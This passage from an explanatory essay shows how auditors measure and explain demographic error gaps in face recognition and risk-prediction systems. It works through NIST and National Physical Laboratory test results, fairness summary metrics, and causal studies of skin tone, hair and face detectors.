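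Some records don't list a person's race. In one paper in the same review, the most significant difference was between people of "Unknown" race and everyone else, but the researchers set it aside because "Unknown" is not a racial group. It is reasonable not to call this a racial disparity, but auditors shouldn't ignore it, because officials may fail to record race more often for people they deal with in a hurry, or in offices that keep poor records. An auditor who finds such a gap should ask why race is missing before trusting the rates for the named groups.

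## Choosing the error rate, the threshold and the summary figure

Two auditors can agree on everyone's group and still disagree about which group a system treats worse if they measure error differently. In Gender Shades, Face++ misclassified women far more often than men, but its "male" label was less reliable than its "female" label.

The reliability of the labels depends on who is in the test, however. If women had made up 10% of the politicians instead of 44.6%, and Face++ had still recognised 78.7% of them and mislabelled 0.7% of the men, the share of "female" labels that were correct would have been

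0.1 × 0.787 / (0.1 × 0.787 + 0.9 × 0.007) = 93%,

against 98% for "male" labels. The "female" label would now be the less reliable one, although the software would have treated every face exactly as before.

Auditors of face recognition also have to choose a match threshold and, for a search, a database. Tests by NIST and the National Physical Laboratory show how much these choices matter.

### NIST's tests by country of birth

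The 2019 NIST study by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka is still the best-known evidence on face recognition and race. Its main result was that false positive rates differed between groups far more than miss rates, which often varied by a factor of less than 3. On good photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia. But NIST noted in a later summary that some Chinese algorithms had higher false match rates for Europeans, and that some search algorithms had only small gaps between groups.

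For most of its photographs, NIST knows where the person was born but not their race. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, explains that the current search test therefore uses eight groups: women and men born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and eastern Europe. NIST chose countries with little recent migration from other continents, so that birthplace would be a reasonable guide to ethnicity, and combined neighbouring countries to get larger samples. These groups suit a border agency but are less useful to a police force in London, because a Black woman born in Britain belongs to none of them.

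Each algorithm searches a database of about 350,000 people for about 654,000 people, only some of whom are in it. NIST applies one threshold to everyone, because a working system usually cannot adjust its threshold to the person in the picture. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the FPIR for East European women is 0.2%, and it lists false positives and misses in separate tables.

Algorithms differ greatly on this test. For one of the guide's example algorithms, about 40% of searches for East Asian women who are not in the database return a wrong face at this threshold, an FPIR about 200 times that for East European women. For another algorithm, no group's FPIR is above 0.6%, which is three times the rate for East European women. NIST says that some developers have reduced their gaps since 2019, but that leading algorithms still generally have uneven error rates across groups.

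For verification, NIST reports false match rates for 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, but reports misses only by region. It measures false matches on pairs of good portraits, and misses on airport photographs at a stricter threshold. No single deployment would therefore produce both of the results a buyer sees for an algorithm.

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk given in June, presented results for a recent verification algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics. These are the false match rates when it compared two men aged 20 to 35 who were born in the same country:

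| Country of birth | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The rate for Ghana is about 15 times the rate for Poland. Adding women and other ages makes the range much wider. NIST's guide has a chart for the same algorithm at the same threshold, in which the rate is 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65 and 1 in 16,000 for young Polish men, a ratio of more than 200. The two charts disagree somewhat about the Polish men, but the difference between the ratios comes mostly from how many groups each chart includes.

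### How the database changes the gap

If nearly all false matches occur within a group, its FPIR is roughly the number of its members in the database multiplied by its false match rate:

FPIR ≈ n × FMR.

NIST's database contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. East Asian women therefore have more than three times as many chances of a false match as East European women. Dividing by the group sizes turns the FPIR ratio of 200 into a ratio per comparison:

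200 × 27,994 / 94,115 ≈ 59.

The guide also mentions an FPIR that is 19 times as high for West African women as for East European women. The same calculation gives 19 × 27,994 / 10,675, or about 50. Most of the difference between the ratios of 200 and 19 comes from how many women of each group are in the database. For this reason, NIST warns readers not to generalize from its FPIR table to other databases. The formula does not suit every search algorithm.

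The make-up of a database can reverse a disparity. Suppose a security firm used the Innovatrics algorithm with a watchlist of 20 young men born in Ghana and 400 born in Poland. The FPIR would be about 20/1,550, or 1.3%, for Ghanaian men and 400/24,000, or 1.7%, for Polish men. The software would still be 15 times as likely to confuse two Ghanaian men as two Polish men, but a Polish passer-by would be more likely to trigger a false alert.

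Critics also object that NIST's photographs are too good to represent real use. NIST replies that large gaps in false positive rates appear even with good photographs. It concedes that poor photographs could widen or narrow those gaps, depending on the algorithm, and that nobody has fully worked out how.

### The software behind the Police National Database

When the National Physical Laboratory tested the German company Cognitec's software, which British police use to search custody photographs, it grouped volunteers by how they described their own ethnicity. The 401 volunteers came from acting agencies and the police cadets. Of these, 98 described themselves as Asian, 111 as Black, 168 as white and 24 as mixed or other. The laboratory left the mixed or other group out of its results by ethnicity.

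The laboratory collected several kinds of photographs of the volunteers, including phone pictures and selfies. It then searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each combination of the three ethnic groups and two sexes. In 3,513 searches the database also held a picture of the volunteer, and with no threshold the software ranked the right person first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches the volunteer was not in the database, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive.

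| Threshold | White FPIR | Asian FPIR | Black FPIR | Black rate divided by white rate | Black rate minus white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 4.4 | 39.4 points |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 9.9 | 21.3 points |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 138 | 5.5 points |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | undefined | 0.6 points |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | undefined | none |

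In the last two columns, the ratio between the Black and white rates grows about thirtyfold as the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, while the difference between them shrinks by more than four-fifths. I think the difference is the better guide to how much harm the higher threshold prevents, because the software wrongly returns candidates in 5.5% of searches for Black people at 0.80, compared with 51% at 0.70. The ratio is more useful for comparing how the remaining harm is divided between the two groups, but reported alone it would suggest that raising the threshold made the software far more biased.

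The 5.5% FPIR for Black people at 0.80 also hides a large gap between women and men. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, who had a lower rate than Asian people of either sex.

At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software missed more people. It found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people. It found 83.0% of Black men, the lowest rate of any group, and 90.1% of Black women. An auditor who reports misses at 0.90 instead of false positives at 0.80 will therefore identify Black men, rather than Black women, as the worst-affected group. Asian people had the lowest miss rate at 0.90, although their false positive rate at 0.80 was a hundred times that of white people.

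Some of these differences are more certain than others. The gap in misses between white and Black people had a p-value of 0.033, which is significant at the 5% level but would not be after a Bonferroni correction for the three pairs of ethnic groups. The gap between Black men and Black women had a p-value of 0.051, just above the 5% level. These results don't justify treating the first gap as established and the second as absent.

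### Who appears among the candidates

A false match in a retrospective search affects the person wrongly returned as a match, so the laboratory also counted the top candidates by ethnicity and sex in searches for people who were not in the database. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, 37% of these candidates were Black women and 4% were white men.

The laboratory repeated the calculation so that each group's share of searches matched its share of arrests, because police do not search for equal numbers of people from each group. The first column below is calculated from the arrest figures the laboratory used.

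| Group | Share of searches | Share of wrong top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |

White men were now the largest group among the wrong candidates, and Black women's share had fallen from 37% to 9%. The laboratory concluded that who the police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. This fairly explains the change between the two calculations, but the table also shows how much the algorithm contributes. Black women's share of the wrong candidates is about nine times their share of the searches, while white men's share of the wrong candidates is less than half their share of the searches.

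These shares come from a database with equal numbers of each group, which the real one is unlikely to have. If a database of the same size were 75% white and 15% Black instead of a third each, the formula above would give an FPIR at 0.80 of about 0.09% for white people and 2.5% for Black people, and the ratio would fall from 138 to about 28.

### One set of results, many headlines

Dozens of algorithms are hard to compare when each has a separate error rate for every group, so testers also summarise each algorithm's rates in a single number. NIST lists several such measures for each verification algorithm. These measures give very different impressions of the three rates for the British police software at a threshold of 0.80 (0.04%, 4.0% and 5.5%).

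| Summary measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst rate over best rate | 5.5 / 0.04 | 138 |
| Worst rate over geometric mean | 5.5 / 0.96 | 5.7 |
| Worst rate over arithmetic mean | 5.5 / 3.18 | 1.7 |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean of three rates is the cube root of their product, here (0.04 × 4.0 × 5.5)^(1/3), and one very low rate pulls it down sharply. A newspaper could accurately report that the software's false positive rate was 138 times as high for Black people as for white people, and the vendor could accurately reply that the highest group's rate was only 1.7 times the arithmetic mean.

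The ratio of 138 is unstable because it depends almost entirely on the white rate. The standard error of that rate is 0.04%, the same as the rate itself, as happens when one volunteer accounts for all of a group's false positives. Probably one search for one white woman went wrong. If none had, the ratio would be undefined, and if two had, it would be 69. The exact multiple is therefore uncertain, although white people clearly had far fewer false positives.

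The 1.7 has a different weakness, because the worst group is part of the average it is compared with. With three groups, this measure can't exceed 3, even if one group has all the errors, and with NIST's 50 groups the limit is 50. An auditor therefore can't compare the figure across tests that use different numbers of groups.

Splitting the three groups by sex changes the summary figure again. White men had no false positives at the 0.80 threshold, so the best rate and the geometric mean are zero, and the two measures that divide by them can't be calculated. The third, the worst rate divided by the arithmetic mean, rises from 1.7 to 3.2 because Black women's 9.9% is no longer averaged with Black men's 0.4%.

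An international standard for biometric testing requires two summaries: the worst rate over the geometric mean, and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all groups have the same rate and approaches 1 when one of many groups has all the errors. To calculate it, add up the differences between every pair of rates, then divide by the number of groups times the sum of the rates:

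(3.96 + 5.46 + 1.50) / (3 × 9.54) = 0.38.

A common correction for small numbers of groups raises the Gini coefficient to 0.57. A reader can't tell from either figure which group has the high rate, or whether the rates are high enough to matter. Rates of 0.0004%, 0.04% and 0.055% would produce the same Gini coefficient, and the same ratio of 138 between the highest and lowest rates, with a hundredth of the false positives.

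Vendors can use a summary figure as an advertising slogan. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised its results in NIST's search test as "Top Tier in Fairness for False Positive Identification Rate" and told customers they could be confident of complying with the world's most demanding AI regulations. The slogan covers only false positives on NIST's database at NIST's threshold, and a good rank there cannot establish that a particular police force complies with the law.

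### What the police did about the threshold

British police chiefs had to choose between the settings in the laboratory's table, and their choice caused a public dispute. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that they had learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold to reduce it. A month later the council reversed the order, after forces complained that the software was producing too few leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

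That fall alone supports neither side, because it does not show how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 reduced the TPIR only from 99.8% to 99.0%, while the overall FPIR fell from 32.6% to 2.7%. With photographs as good as those, nearly all the lost leads would have been wrong. Crime scene images are often much worse, and with those a stricter threshold would discard more correct matches. The forces could have estimated how many they lost by checking a sample of the searches that no longer returned anyone.

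The forces had a legitimate interest in finding suspects, and officers review the candidates before acting on them. But the burden of the lower threshold fell mainly on people who had no part in the decision, and more heavily on women and Black and Asian people. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, said it was disappointed not to have been told about the bias despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias" and would test it in operation early in 2026.

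### A replacement with a perfect score

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) evaluates the algorithm intended for the Home Office's new face matching service. It used the same volunteers and kinds of photographs as the Cognitec test. The lowest score for two pictures of the same person was 3981, and the highest score for two different people was 3051. Any threshold between those numbers therefore gave a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of 0% for every group.

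Differences appeared outside that range. The laboratory lowered the threshold until the overall FPIR was 5%, and raised it until the overall TPIR was 95%.

| Group | FPIR at threshold 2010 | TPIR at threshold 7727 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 3.5% | 95.2% |
| Asian | 6.3% | 97.4% |
| Black | 6.6% | 92.5% |
| Black women | 9.1% | 90.2% |
| Black men | 3.6% | 95.3% |

The differences between ethnic groups were statistically significant for TPIR but not for FPIR. Black women had more misses than Black men here, the reverse of the result for Cognitec. An auditor therefore can't assume that two products will miss the same group most often.

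The new algorithm looks like an improvement. At a threshold that gave it an overall FPIR of 2%, close to Cognitec's 2.7%, its rate for Black people was 1.6 times its rate for white people, compared with 138 times for Cognitec. The 138 is a fragile figure, but the difference is still large, which suggests that gaps as large as Cognitec's are avoidable.

The perfect score needs more caution because the laboratory found the safe range from this test's scores, and scores for new faces could fall inside it. Finding no false positives among 60 Black women is also compatible with up to about 6% of Black women triggering one. The photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, and the laboratory says that police may have to adjust the threshold for poorer images. "No statistically significant bias" therefore accurately describes the algorithm at a threshold of 3500 on these photographs, but not at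 every setting.

### Three people and seven false alerts

In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory published its test of Corsight's live recognition software. The footage showed the same volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff in 2022, usually ten times each, among ordinary crowds. The laboratory judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55 but not at 50 with a watchlist of 18,000.

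At a threshold of 55, there were seven false alerts in almost 4,000 walks, even with a test watchlist of 180,000. The false positive identification rate was 0.54% for Black volunteers, 0.10% for Asian volunteers and zero for white volunteers. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

The seven alerts came from only three people: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The published rate for the 60 Black women was 0.83%, and 60 × 0.83% is 0.5, so the one woman must have set off an alert on about half of her ten walks. The two men set off one each. The woman's five alerts all come from one face, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence about Black women.

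With three people, chance is hard to rule out. If ethnicity made no difference, three people picked at random from the Asian, Black and white volunteers would all be Asian or Black about 17% of the time. But the result is equally poor evidence that the software treats everyone alike. Two of the 111 Black volunteers set off false alerts, which is compatible with a true share of about 0.2% to 6%. For the 168 white volunteers, the range is zero to about 2%. "Not statistically significant" here means the test was too small to distinguish equal treatment from a large disparity.

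Lower thresholds produce more false alerts and therefore more evidence.

| Threshold | White FPIR | Asian FPIR | Black FPIR | People with a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.00% | 0.10% | 0.54% | 3 |
| 50 | 0.00% | 0.20% | 1.71% | 10 |
| 45 | 0.12% | 0.71% | 3.52% | 27 |

The order of the groups is the same in every row. The differences become statistically significant at 50 because ten people set off false alerts instead of three. The disparity probably continues at 55, where false alerts are too rare for a test with 401 volunteers to reveal it.

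This distinction matters because, in the laboratory's 2025 tests, a system could be called equitable simply because the differences were not statistically significant. A vendor would have a better chance of passing with 100 volunteers than with 1,000, since small tests rarely detect differences. Requiring a test large enough to detect a gap of a stated size would remove that advantage.

Combining results from different sessions can distort the comparison of misses. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 90.8% of Black volunteers and 87.6% of white ones, again not a significant difference. But the TPIR ranged from 84.2% on one day in Oxford Street to 93.3% on another in Piccadilly Circus, and more of the Black volunteers attended the Piccadilly session. Suppose the software recognised white people at those two rates and Black people 2 percentage points less often at both places. If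 two-thirds of the Black volunteers but only a third of the white ones had walked at Piccadilly Circus, the overall TPIR would be 88.3% for Black people and 87.2% for white people, even though the software recognised Black people less often at each place. Comparing people within each session avoids this problem.

The verdict at 50 also depended on the length of the watchlist. For the 2026 test, the laboratory accepted a significant difference if its effect on people was small enough, and it used police guidance that fewer than 1 in 1,000 passers-by should trigger a false alert. It estimated rates for shorter watchlists by dividing the measured FPIR by 10 or 100, which assumes that false alerts increase in proportion to the number of faces on the list.

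At a threshold of 50, Black women had the highest FPIR, an estimated 0.267% with a watchlist of 18,000 and 0.027% with one of 1,800. The software failed with the longer list and passed with the shorter one. If 10,000 Black women who were not on the list walked past, about 27 would set off false alerts with the longer list and about three with the shorter one. The pass therefore reflects a real benefit, because far fewer women would be wrongly flagged. But the relative gap between the groups is the same with both lists, and if a force later added names to its watchlist, the same software could fail at the same threshold.

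## Working out what causes a gap

Error rates by group show which groups a system makes more mistakes on, but not why. People with different skin tones also tend to differ in hairstyle, make-up, face shape and how they appear on camera. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder if it is correlated with the group and also affects the error rate.

Suppose a gender classifier misclassifies 30% of short-haired women and 5% of long-haired women, whatever their skin tone. If 80% of the darker-skinned women in a test have short hair, the error rate for darker-skinned women is 25%. If only 20% of the lighter-skinned women have short hair, their error rate is 10%. The test shows a gap of 15 percentage points by skin tone, although changing a woman's skin tone would not change her result. The darker-skinned women in the test are still misclassified more often, but adding pictures of long-haired,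 darker-skinned women to the training data would not fix the problem.

For face software, the main rival explanations are these:

| Possible cause | How it could produce a gap | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers used few faces from one group | Retrain the same system on a different mix of people |
| Lighting and exposure | The picture is too dark for dark skin or too bright for pale skin | Photograph the same people in different light |
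| Camera | Some cameras record less detail in dark areas | Run the same software on pictures from several cameras |
| Pose | A fixed camera catches tall or short people at an angle | Adjust the camera's height |
| Hairstyle | Hair covers the face, or the software takes short hair as a sign of a man | Change the hair or crop it out |
| Make-up | The software takes lipstick as a sign of a woman | Photograph people with and without it |
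| Face shape | The software handles some features worse than others | Compare people with the same skin tone and different features |
| Label errors | Annotators put people in the wrong group | Label the faces again and recount |

### Changing the skin tone in a photograph

Gender Shades found the highest error rates among darker-skinned women. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM, one of the audited companies, tested whether skin tone itself was responsible by editing the skin in portraits similar to the audit's. They rebuilt the audit's parliamentary benchmark with 1,204 portraits and ran IBM's August 2018 classifier on it. The classifier was right about 82.5% of the 212 darker-skinned women and 98.5% of the 296 lighter-skinned women.

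In these portraits, light and dark skin differed almost entirely in brightness, so the researchers could lighten or darken a face by changing that alone. A simple method shifted the brightness by a fixed amount, and a slower, more realistic one matched the whole distribution of brightness to that of a lighter or darker face.

The classifier gave each face a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male). Lightening the skin of the darker-skinned women changed the score by no more than 0.1 for 86.6% of them with the simple method and 76.6% with the realistic one. Five of the 212 women were classified correctly only after the simple edit, and nine only after the realistic edit. Darkening the skin of the lighter-skinned women produced no new errors with the simple method and two with the realistic one.

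Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type has a minimal effect by itself. That is fair for most of the women, but the realistic edit corrected a larger share of the errors. An accuracy of 82.5% means about 37 errors among 212 women, and the edit corrected nine of them, or about a quarter. (This count does not subtract any women whom the classifier got wrong only after the edit.) The edit also moved the average score slightly towards "female", with a 95% interval of −0.071 to −0.003. Skin tone may therefore have contributed to a minority of the errors.

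The experiment also does not rule out exposure as a cause, because brightening a finished picture cannot restore detail the camera lost by underexposing the face.

### Hair, make-up and face shape

The researchers noticed that most of the darker-skinned women IBM's software misclassified had short hair. They labelled every woman's hair as short or long and compared the software's accuracy for the two groups.

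| | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

Of the darker-skinned women, 72% had short hair, compared with 46% of the lighter-skinned women. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much hair length matters. They imply an overall accuracy of 79.8% for darker-skinned women and 95.1% for lighter-skinned women. If 46% of the darker-skinned women had had short hair, their accuracy would have been

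0.46 × 75% + 0.54 × 92% = 84.2%.

The gap would have shrunk from about 15 points to 11, so the difference in hair length accounts for a little under a third of it. This estimate is rough because the hair figures are inconsistent with the paper's 98.5% accuracy for lighter-skinned women.

To remove hair altogether, Muthukumar and colleagues cropped the portraits to the face and trained new classifiers for the cropped pictures. One correctly classified 66.3% of the darker-skinned women and 80.6% of the lighter-skinned women, and the others showed a similar gap. This shows that a gap can arise without hair, but it doesn't support their inference that hair is unimportant. The new classifiers were not IBM's product, which was given pictures that included hair and may have relied on it.

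Finally, they looked for the smallest part of each picture that a classifier needed to give the same answer. For women, this was mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, which suggested to the researchers that the software relied on make-up and on face structure more common among women of European descent. This is weaker evidence than the skin tone experiment because they used a simpler classifier of their own and did not change anyone's make-up or features.

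### Varying one trait at a time in synthetic faces

Editing hair convincingly in a real photograph was difficult in 2018. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues avoided the problem by generating the faces. All four researchers worked for Amazon's cloud division, whose classifier Buolamwini and Raji had criticized the year before.

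An image generator turns a list of numbers into a face, and changing the numbers in a particular direction mostly changes one trait, such as hair length. The researchers made 1,000 sets of eight matching faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. Because the generator did not always produce the intended traits, five annotators rated each trait in each picture. The researchers then removed unrealistic or ambiguous faces and those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 pictures.

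The researchers tested two classifiers they had trained themselves. On a copy of the parliamentary benchmark, both did much worse on darker-skinned women than on any other group. On the synthetic faces, skin tone had a negligible effect once the analysis accounted for the other traits, while gender, hair length, facial hair, make-up and age all mattered. Error rates were higher for women with short hair. The parliamentary portraits could not have shown this clearly because they include few lighter-skinned women with short hair.

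The parliamentary results suggest adding more images of darker-skinned women to the training data, while the synthetic results suggest adding more images of short-haired women and long-haired men of every race.

However, the generator introduced its own confounders. It sometimes added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair. It also tended to add earrings when it turned a darker-skinned man into a woman, which the researchers discovered only after the annotators had finished. If the classifiers associated earrings with women, they would have done unusually well on darker-skinned women, and the experiment would have hidden a real weakness. The generator was also trained mostly on white faces, so its dark-skinned faces may lack some features of the African politicians in the real portraits.

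Both experiments suggest that the colour of the skin in a finished picture has little effect on gender classifiers. Their findings on hair conflict less than they seem to, because a classifier can rely on hair when it is visible and still perform unequally when it is not. IBM's was the only commercial product used in either experiment, so the 2017 errors by Microsoft's and Face++'s products could have had other causes.

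*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extends the synthetic method to software that compares two faces. This is harder because the pictures don't show real people, so human judges have to decide whether two pictures could show the same person. The researchers collected 555,000 human judgments for 48,000 pairs.

### Why misses and false matches need separate explanations

In face recognition, a gap in misses between groups can have a different cause from a gap in false matches. NIST attributes misses largely to poor photographs, such as underexposed pictures of people with dark skin, overexposed pictures of people with pale skin, or pictures taken with the camera at the wrong height for a very tall or short person. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, mainly because two people's faces are alike. NIST adds that a group may have more false matches if the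 developer's training data included too few of its members.

Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, described a test for the US Department of Homeland Security in which 363 volunteers used 11 commercial camera systems. One matching algorithm then compared the new pictures with other photographs of the same people, a comparison that results in a miss if the similarity score is too low. Darker skin was associated with lower similarity scores and longer transactions, and measured skin reflectance predicted both better than self-identified race did.

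The matching algorithm was the same throughout, so the comparison isolates the camera systems' contribution. The effect of skin reflectance varied between systems and almost disappeared on the most accurate one. But a lower score causes a miss only if it falls below the match threshold.

The same group later examined 148 combinations of cameras and algorithms, looking for the smallest set of personal characteristics that predicted each combination's scores well (Sirotin and Vemury, 2021). Face lightness was in 61% of these sets. Race was in only 6%, and always alongside lightness. People wearing glasses tended to have lower scores, as did taller people, probably because of the camera's height. Men often had higher scores than women, but this difference appeared less than half as often when both photographs were taken on the same day, so changes in women's appearance between photographs may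 explain part of it.

Krishnapriya and colleagues studied false matches and reached a different conclusion about skin tone. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of work by two American universities, describes their experiments. Earlier studies had generally found more false matches among Black people than among white people at the same threshold. Comparing those groups cannot separate the effects of skin tone and face shape, so the researchers studied only Black men, using a large collection of mugshot-style photographs.

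The researchers used two matching algorithms and took two samples of pairs from each. One sample contained pairs of different men who scored high enough to be falsely matched at a threshold that lets through one comparison in 10,000. The other contained pairs with ordinary scores. If darker skin caused false matches, darker-skinned men should have been more common in the high-scoring sample than in the ordinary one. For example, if half of all pairs were of darker-skinned men and those pairs produced false matches at twice the rate of the others, they would make up two-thirds of the false matches.

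Three people rated the skin tone in each picture from I to VI, and at least two of them agreed on 93% to 96% of the pictures. The ratings hardly differed between the two samples. The researchers got the same result when they corrected each picture's colour using the grey background behind the sitter and repeated the experiment with six raters and an automatic measure.

For one Black man with 150 photographs, the automatic measure mostly gave types I to III before the correction and types III to V after it.

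These experiments are good evidence that skin tone does not drive false matches among Black men. They are weaker evidence about the gap between Black and white people, because almost none of the men had tones I or II. The review also cites a study in which Black men under 40 had more false matches than white men of that age, but older Black men had fewer than older white men. Skin tone alone would not easily explain that reversal.

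Cook's and Krishnapriya's results can both be right, because they concern different errors. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) draw the same distinction in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*. A camera that captures dark skin poorly makes two pictures of one person look less alike, which causes misses, but it does not necessarily make two different people look more alike, which would cause false matches.

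However, the two errors do not have entirely separate causes. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* shows that false matches become more common when both faces in a pair are underexposed or both are overexposed. Such pictures carry less information about the face. Good lighting should therefore prevent some false matches as well as misses, although NIST's results on excellent photographs show that it will not eliminate false matches.

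### How label errors can point to the wrong cause

Howard and colleagues used a simulation to show what happens when researchers measure skin tone badly. They took real measurements from 345 Black and white volunteers and made up a similarity score for each person, based on gender, age, skin lightness and random variation, but not on race. They then used a standard statistical procedure to select the characteristics that predicted the scores, and repeated this 1,000 times with resampled volunteers.

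| How they measured skin lightness | Procedure chose lightness | Procedure chose race |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-held colorimeter | 97.2% | 16.5% |
| Photographs from various cameras and days | 29.2% | 99.6% |

When skin lightness was estimated from the photographs, the procedure nearly always identified race as the cause, even though race had no effect. Race predicted a volunteer's true skin lightness better than the photographs did, so the procedure attributed the effect of skin lightness to race.

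The same problem can work in the other direction. If face shape causes errors and an auditor's only stand-in for it is the label "Black" or "white", an exact measurement of skin lightness might predict the errors better because it contains more detail. So skin lightness can predict errors better than race in a statistical model without being the cause. Cook and colleagues' 2019 finding is more convincing because the effect of skin lightness also changed with the camera.

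### Tracing a gap to one component

The clearest explanation of a gap comes from a more recent test of airport-style kiosks. For *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) asked 624 volunteers to try two systems already in limited use. System A failed to get a usable picture of two people, compared with 44 for System B.

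System B failed for 9.4% of Black volunteers and 4.0% of white volunteers. The researchers modelled these failures and found that skin lightness, head coverings, glasses and age predicted them, and that race added nothing useful to the model. For a person of average age without glasses or a head covering, the predicted failure rate rose from 0.45% for the lightest skin in the sample to 8.03% for the darkest.

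They suspected System B's face detector, an old method from OpenCV, a free and very popular software library. To check, they ran three free detectors on the pictures that System A had taken, because System B's pictures lacked many of the faces that were hard to detect.

| Detector | Missed faces in System A's pictures | Missed faces in carefully posed pictures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV's older method | 8.36% | 0.32% |
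| Dlib | 4.02% | 0% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% |

With OpenCV's older detector, the predicted rate of missed faces in System A's pictures ranged from 0.28% for the lightest skin to 24.34% for the darkest. The neural network found every face in the same pictures, so they contained enough information for detection. But the older detector did well on carefully posed pictures taken against a grey background. The gap came from using an old detector on pictures taken in ordinary conditions, and changing either the detector or the conditions could have removed most of it.

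An auditor who can swap one component and test the same people again can learn which repair would work, without having to settle whether skin tone is the real cause.

### Does balanced training data close the gap?

Companies often blame gaps on training data, and a few researchers have tested this by training the same system on different mixes of people. The best example in the review of demographic variations concerns men and women. Albiero and colleagues kept the number of people and pictures constant and changed only the share of women. These are the accuracies on white faces for their best-performing method:

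| Share of women in the training data | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% | 94.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| 75% | 98.6% | 97.6% |
| 100% | 90.9% | 97.7% |

Adding women to an all-male training set clearly made the system work better for women, so training data was part of the cause. But equal numbers of women and men still left a gap of 1.8 percentage points, and going from 50% to 75% women narrowed it mostly by making the system worse for men.

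Albiero and colleagues traced another part of the gap to women's hairstyles, which cover the ears and sides of the face more often than men's do. In the mugshot-style collection, the face filled 25% to 45% of most women's pictures and 45% to 70% of most men's. When they masked the pictures and matched men with women who showed about the same area of face, the miss rate for Black and white women fell to the men's level or slightly below, but women still had more false matches. In separate experiments, matching men and women on the variation in face height, or on the ratio of width to height, made no visible difference.

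### When the best possible prediction is still unequal

For systems that predict outcomes from records, better data may not close the gap, even in principle. Pfohl and colleagues consider the best possible predictor, one whose score equals a person's true chance of the outcome given the available information, and ask whether it would perform equally well for every group.

Suppose a hospital uses one test to predict which patients will fall ill within a year. In both groups, 10% of patients with a low result and 60% of those with a high result fall ill. The most accurate rule is to predict illness for everyone with a high result and nobody else.

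| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low result | 800 | 500 |
| High result | 200 | 500 |
| Fall ill | 200 | 350 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 75% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 86% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 31% |

A given test result means the same thing in both groups, and nobody could predict more accurately from the test. Accuracy is lower for group B because more of its members have a high result, and predictions for those patients are right only 60% of the time, compared with 90% for other patients.

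Equal accuracy would be a bad sign here, because the hospital could achieve it by wrongly flagging about 112 group A patients with low results, which would lower that group's accuracy to 75%. An auditor who checked only for equal accuracy would approve the worse system.

Groups can differ in several ways, and Pfohl and colleagues show that each calls for a different comparison. They use causal diagrams to work out what an auditor would have to hold fixed for the gap to disappear.

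| Pattern | Example | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | One group has more high test results, but each result means the same | The test results |
| Outcome shift | The same test result carries a higher risk in one group | Neither the results nor the outcome is enough |
| Label shift | An infection is more common in one group but causes the same symptoms | The outcome, if the model does not use group membership |
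| Presentation shift | An illness is equally common in both groups but causes different symptoms | Neither the symptoms nor the outcome is enough |

Under outcome or presentation shift, a model generally predicts better if its inputs include each person's group. If the resulting model is the best possible one for each group, controlling for predicted risk will account for the remaining difference in performance.

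### How the weighted evaluation works

To hold something fixed, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population until it resembles one group, then compare the two. In the hospital example, an auditor who wants to examine group B gives each patient a weight equal to the share of people with the same test result who belong to group B. That is 500/1,300, or 0.38, for a low result and 500/700, or 0.71, for a high one. Half of the weighted population then has a high result, as in group B, and its accuracy is

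0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%.

Group B's own accuracy is also 75%, so the difference is zero. The test results fully explain why group B's accuracy is below the overall 79.5%.

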